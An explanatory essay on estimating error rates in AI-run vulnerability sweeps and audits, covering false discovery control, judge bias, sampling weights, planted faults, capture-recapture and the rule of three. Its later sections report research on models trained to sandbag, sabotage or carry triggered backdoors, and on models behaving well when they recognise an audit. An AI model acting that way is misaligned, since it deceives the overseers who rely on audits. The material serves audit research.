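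The original guarantees assume independent p-values. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence* (2021) extends them to tests with positive dependence over short stretches. That may cover several files in one change, but a scanner can also repeat the same mistake months later. With e-values, LOND controls the false discovery rate under any dependence, provided the team reports a finding only when its e-value is at least 1/(βₜ(D + 1)). The reason is the same as in the e-BH proof.

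### Biased judges and reused data

All these guarantees assume that the agent measures each result correctly. In practice, a second model often judges the replies. Suppose the target model in the refusal example refuses exactly 20% of requests, but the judge also mislabels 10% of the non-refusals as refusals. The apparent refusal rate is then 28%, and the average multiplier rises from 1 to 1.15. After 20 replies, the expected e-value is about 16 instead of 1. More queries increase the apparent evidence for the false claim.

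Repeating the test with the same judge will not reveal the judge's bias. Madras and colleagues used the same discovery agent to search and to verify, with model-written graders for the replies, so their estimates of the false discovery rate could miss a bias shared by both steps. A team can check a sample of the judge's labels by hand. It can also compare two kinds of prompts using one judge, which cancels the bias if the judge errs equally often on both.

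The results also depend on the choice of tests. In Asiaee's experiments, a simplified copy that kept half of one layer's units agreed with the original 99% of the time when each intervention swapped about a tenth of the units' values, but only 69% of the time when it swapped half. A confidence sequence can be valid for either figure, but neither figure is enough to determine whether the copy works like the original.

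An agent can also invalidate an e-value by using the same replies to write a hypothesis and to test it. Suppose it tries 40 kinds of request, seven times each, and the model refuses each kind 20% of the time. The chance that at least one kind gets five or more refusals is about 17%. If the agent then writes a hypothesis about that kind and counts the same seven replies as evidence, it starts with an e-value of 38 for a false claim. The e-value should instead start at 1 and use only new replies. The same applies when the agent rewords a hypothesis after seeing the results, and the new wording counts as another hypothesis. Madras and colleagues leave open whether a method can safely allow reused data or edited hypotheses.

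Registering a hypothesis in advance helps only if the agent has not seen the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that anyone can query a released model repeatedly before registering an analysis of it, and proposes registering analyses for the next model instead. An agent can likewise read a source file before writing down what it expects to find there, so new evidence has to come from running the program.

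## Estimating what a sweep got wrong and what it missed

When reviewers run out of time, they still don't know how many of the unreviewed candidates are real or how many real problems the scan missed. A random sample of the candidates gives a good estimate of the first number. Estimating the second requires indirect methods, such as planting known faults or comparing two scans, and these estimates can be badly wrong without any sign of it in the result.

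### Reviewing a sample from every tier

Suppose a scanner sorts 2,000 candidates into three tiers by confidence, with 400 in the middle tier. Reviewers pick 50 of the 400 at random and find that 10 are real. The tier's estimated precision is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 34%, so between 40 and 135 of the 400 are probably real. If the reviewers take 50 candidates from each tier, the results might look like this:

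| Tier | Candidates | Reviewed | Real | Weight | Estimated real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 50 | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Middle | 400 | 50 | 10 | 8 | 80 |
| Low | 1,500 | 50 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| All | 2,000 | 150 | 51 | | 190 |

Each reviewed candidate's weight is one divided by its probability of selection. Low-tier candidates had a 1 in 30 chance of review, so each one reviewed represents 30. The weighted estimate is 190 real findings among 2,000 candidates, a precision of 9.5%. Without weights, the 51 real findings in 150 reviews would give an estimate of 34%, and a team that reviewed only the high tier would report 80%.

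Weighting works for any selection rule that gives every candidate a known, nonzero chance of selection. It can't help a team that starts with the most severe findings and stops when time runs out, because the candidates further down, which most need review, had no chance of it. Reviewers found one real bug in the low tier, but the total there could be anywhere from 1 to 160, so any extra reviews should go to that tier.

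In May, Anthropic used its review of 1,752 candidates to estimate how many of all 6,202 candidates rated high or critical were severe vulnerabilities. Reviewers had upheld that rating for 62.4% of the 1,752, so Anthropic projected a total of nearly 3,900. If the 1,752 were a random sample, the projection would be accurate to within about 120. If reviewers chose them in some other way, the total could be as low as 1,094, the number already confirmed. The same uncertainty applies to the 94.2% valid rate in November.

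A team that samples each group in proportion to its size doesn't need to weight the results. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) used this method to examine 390 apparent false alarms from a model that checks solutions step by step. Logical errors made up 39% of the alarms, so 20 of the 50 sampled alarms came from that group. The verdicts included "unclear" and a category for alarms that correctly flagged an error in a solution mislabelled as correct. If reviewers can't resolve five of the 50 middle-tier candidates, the sample's precision is between 20% and 30%, even before accounting for sampling error.

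### Planting known faults

A scanner can have high precision and still have low recall. *RealVuln* (2026) tested scanners on deliberately vulnerable Python projects. Grok 4.20 had the highest precision, 93%, but found only 26% of the vulnerabilities.

To measure recall, a team can plant faults in a private copy of the code, confirm that each one can be triggered, and run the whole sweep without telling the reviewers which faults are planted. Suppose the sweep finds 35 of 50 planted faults (70% recall) and 28 natural bugs. If its recall is the same for natural bugs, the code contains about 28/0.7 = 40 of them, and the sweep missed about 12. The 95% interval for recall is 55% to 82%, which puts the number of natural bugs between 34 and 51.

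Planted faults are probably easier to find than natural ones. People plant the kinds of fault they can think of, while the bugs left in mature code have survived years of review and testing. If the sweep's recall for natural bugs were only 40%, the code would contain 70 of them, and the sweep would have missed 42.

The number of faults per file also affects measured recall. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested models on files with one to nine vulnerabilities. On C code, Llama-3.3-70B found 94% of the vulnerabilities when each file had one, but 46% when each had nine, because models tend to stop after reporting a few. Packing many faults into a few files would therefore understate recall for a codebase where bugs are spread out.

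Recall also depends on the kind of fault. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested a program that checks whether the numbers in a scientific report match their source files. The program flagged all 49 reports with a mismatch and none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared everywhere. A model flagged 23 of those 25. A team that planted only mismatches would have measured the program's recall as 100%. In Snyk's JavaScript comparison, one configuration of Claude Opus 4.6 found all the SQL injections on the reference list and none of the cross-site request forgeries, in which another website sends requests in the user's name. Teams should therefore report recall separately for each kind of fault.

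Any recall figure should come with a false positive rate. In another of Dong's tests, eight readings by a model caught 30% of defective programs and flagged 16% of correct ones. One extra sentence in the instructions raised recall by about 31 percentage points and the false positive rate by about 21. The items assumed to be correct need checking too. Dong read the flags on supposedly clean reports and data and found that some pointed to real defects Dong had introduced by accident.

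Known vulnerabilities are a more natural test than planted ones. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) ran ten cheap models four times on each of 95 vulnerabilities that AISLE had found in eight open-source projects. The best model found 65 of them (68%), but recall varied greatly by language. When briefed on the code, the models found between 71% and 100% of the vulnerabilities in JavaScript but only 16% to 62% of those in C, so recall measured on web applications would be far too optimistic for a kernel.

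Even these results may overstate recall in a real sweep. The scanner was given the files to examine, the vulnerabilities were public, and an AI system had already found all of them. Simecek and colleagues work for or with AISLE, but they have released the data so others can check the selection and scoring.

### Comparing two scans

Capture-recapture estimates the number of missed bugs from the overlap between two scans. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and then count how many animals in a second catch have marks.

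Suppose one scan finds 30 real bugs, another finds 25, and 15 are on both lists. The first scan found 15 of the second scan's 25, which suggests a recall of 60%. Its 30 bugs are then 60% of the total, so there are 50. In general,

total = (bugs found by scan 1 × bugs found by scan 2) / bugs found by both

The scans found 40 distinct bugs between them, so about 10 remain unseen. Chapman's version is less biased when counts are small. It adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result, which gives 49.4 here. The approximate 95% interval runs from 40 to 60, so the number of unseen bugs could be from 0 to 20.

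The team must confirm the bugs and match duplicates before estimating the total. If reviewers mistake three pairs of different bugs for duplicates, the overlap rises to 18 and the estimated total falls to 42. False alarms that appear on only one list raise the estimate.

The method also assumes that a bug found by one scan is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. This fails when some bugs are easier for both. Suppose two scanners examine the 95 vulnerabilities in HoF-Bench, each with the median model's recall in each language, and their errors are independent within a language:

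| Language | Vulnerabilities | Found by each scanner | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 19.5 | 15.8 |
| PHP | 26 | 16.5 | 10.5 |
| C | 45 | 14 | 4.4 |
| All | 95 | 50 | 30.7 |

The formula gives 50 × 50/30.7, or about 81 vulnerabilities. Together the scanners found 69, so the estimate of missed vulnerabilities is 12, but they missed 26. A separate estimate for each language would remove the error in this example, but in practice some bugs within each language are also easier to find than others. With the briefing, all ten models found the same 21 vulnerabilities, and none found 11 others in any of their four runs. Capture-recapture cannot count bugs that neither scanner can find.

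Scanners that work in different ways give better estimates. Dong planted faults in 140 data sets. A program that compared the data with its documentation flagged 92, a model flagged 65, and together they flagged 112, so both flagged 45. The formula gives 92 × 65 / 45 ≈ 133, reasonably close to the true 140.

In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested the method on another problem where the true total was known. Theodoro replayed AI agents' recorded actions on a system whose two activity logs lost entries in the same outages. The 95% interval calculated from those two logs alone contained the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs (another 23 were excluded because of technical faults). When Theodoro added a record of what had changed by the end of each run, the interval from a related method contained the true number in 269. In simulations with other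 kinds of dependence, the intervals were often wrong but almost as narrow as before. A code reader and a fuzzer are therefore a better pair than two runs of one model, although they can still miss the same bugs.

### Estimating what another run would find

A Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next observation will be something new. If n observations include f₁ kinds of thing seen exactly once, the estimate is

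f₁ / n

To see why, we can remove one observation at random. The chance that its kind appears nowhere else in the data is f₁/n. The next observation is in nearly the same position as the one removed, so the chance that its kind is new is about f₁/n.

In *STADS* (2018), Böhme applies this to fuzzing by treating test inputs as sampled animals and the program behaviours they trigger as species. If a million random inputs trigger 50 behaviours exactly once, the next input has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of triggering a new one. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds formulas to predict how this chance falls with more inputs. It also notes that if no error has appeared yet, the estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one, since an error would be a new species.

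A similar estimate works for repeated scans, where f₁ is the number of findings that only one run reported. Wu and colleagues scanned Pillow ten times, and 55 of the 243 reported locations appeared in only one run. An eleventh run should add about 55/10, or 5.5, new locations, not all of them real bugs. A team can use this estimate to decide when another run is no longer worth the review time.

Many bugs can remain even when the estimate is low, because it omits bugs in code that the scan never examines, such as the 16 vulnerabilities in Pillow that the rules excluded. For fuzzing, the estimate covers only the inputs that the fuzzer tends to produce, but an attacker can construct an input that the fuzzer would almost never try.

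### What a clean result rules out

Suppose reviewers check n random units and find no problems. If the true rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided n is above 30.

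In the kernel example, a single scan leaves about 34,600 files unflagged, and 10 or 11 of them have bugs. If reviewers check 300 of these files at random, they have about a 91% chance of finding no bugs. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the unflagged files could still have bugs, or 346 files. Lowering that limit to 0.1%, or about 35 files, would require reviewing 3,000 files and finding no bugs. If reviewers notice only half the bugs in the files they read, these limits double.

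The upper limit is also a poor best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback's *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues that using it as a cautious estimate can lead to worse decisions later, and recommends combining the data with what people already know. If earlier evidence is worth about as much as having seen one bug in 1,000 files, then 300 more clean files lower the estimate to one in 1,300, or about 0.08%, which is much more plausible than 1%.

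The rule of three is least useful for a fault that someone has hidden, because it limits only how often the fault occurs in ordinary use and can't show that the fault is absent. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The trigger involved an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 random texts the model generated, only one related to the backdoor, and even that text would not have activated it. Zero activations in 512 texts puts the rate below 0.6%, yet someone who knows the trigger can activate the backdoor whenever they like.

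### Audits of models with planted behaviours

An alignment audit looks for harmful goals or hidden behaviours in a model. To learn how far to trust an audit that finds nothing, researchers plant behaviours in some models and ask auditors to find them. The most useful tests also include models with nothing planted, which show how often auditors wrongly flag a model.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test at the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. One team trained two models to sandbag by imitating a weaker model, and gave three normal models distracting habits such as double negatives. A second team, the auditors, had 160 hours of staff time to tell them apart. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three normal models. After 80 more hours, in which they could also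 train the models, the auditors identified the sandbagger they had missed, but judged only two of the five models correctly.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report a much better result at Anthropic. A person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage the company's work and did not accuse either of two normal models. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour. On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one saboteur. It had flagged incriminating conversations from the other two, but the averages and summaries of about 2,100 conversations obscured them. Auditors should therefore read the most suspicious individual results as well as the averages.

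Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, had an AI agent look for malicious fine-tuning. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested agents on 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour. The results compare as follows:

| Test | Planted behaviours found | Normal models accused |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 models |
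| Treutlein and colleagues, person with agent | 3 of 3 models | 0 of 2 models |
| Egler and colleagues, agent with all tools | 56.2% of 160 audits | 1% of 100 audits |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, basic chat tools | 35.5% of audits | No normal models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best added tool | 58.0% of audits | No normal models |

The samples contain too few models for the rule of three, but the exact calculation behind it still works. An auditor that misses 63% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three 5% of the time, and one that accuses 78% of normal models would clear two out of two about 5% of the time.

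The 1% false positive rate is uncertain because the 100 audits covered only five normal models. The detection rate is also very sensitive to the threshold, dropping from 56.2% to 6.2% if the agent is allowed no false accusations. Even if the 1% and 56.2% figures are accurate, only about 5% of the agent's accusations would be right if one fine-tuning job in 1,000 were malicious. Egler and colleagues attribute some of the false accusations to real weaknesses that harmless fine-tuning had accidentally introduced, so their normal models may not have been entirely clean.

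In AuditBench, the agent made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. This scoring measures recall but does not penalise wrong guesses. Success also depended on how the researchers planted and concealed the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest type of model and 22.2% of the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than those that emerge naturally.

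Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal, and an audit that never makes false accusations finds nothing. The chance falls to 5.1% if the audit catches 51.3% of hidden goals, but only to 8.0% if it catches 22.2%. If the model can recognise an audit and behave well throughout, a clean result is almost no evidence that it has no hidden goal. Developers should therefore publish an audit's verdict together with its results on normal models and models with planted behaviours, and describe how hard the planted behaviours were to find.

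### What a sweep report should contain

An outsider should be able to recompute a sweep's error rates from the published counts. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) recommends that reports on AI vulnerability discovery separate raw candidates, merged candidates, submitted reports and accepted findings, and include the number of runs, the review time and the cost of failed runs. Recomputing the error rates takes some further details:

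| What to publish | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| The definition of a true finding, the version scanned and the number of units | Calculate the base rate of confirmed findings and check the multiple-testing correction |
| The model, prompts, runs per unit and threshold, including attempts the team discarded | Repeat the sweep and count hidden tests |
| Raw and merged candidates in each tier, and how many passed each stage | See how much each stage removed |
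| How the team chose candidates for review, and the verdicts in each tier, including unresolved ones | Calculate weighted precision and its interval |
| Planted or known faults by class, with the number found, and clean units with the number flagged | Calculate recall and the false positive rate |
| Which runs and scanners found each confirmed bug | Make capture-recapture and Good-Turing estimates |
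| The number of unflagged units reviewed at random, and the bugs found in them | Limit the rate of missed bugs |
| Reports sent, accepted, rejected, duplicated and pending, with the date of the count | Compare the team's verdicts with the maintainers' |
| Review hours and total cost, including failed runs | Calculate the cost of each true finding |

A team can publish all the counts without revealing how to exploit an unpatched bug. Until the maintainers release their patches, the record of which scanners found which bugs can identify each bug by number alone.
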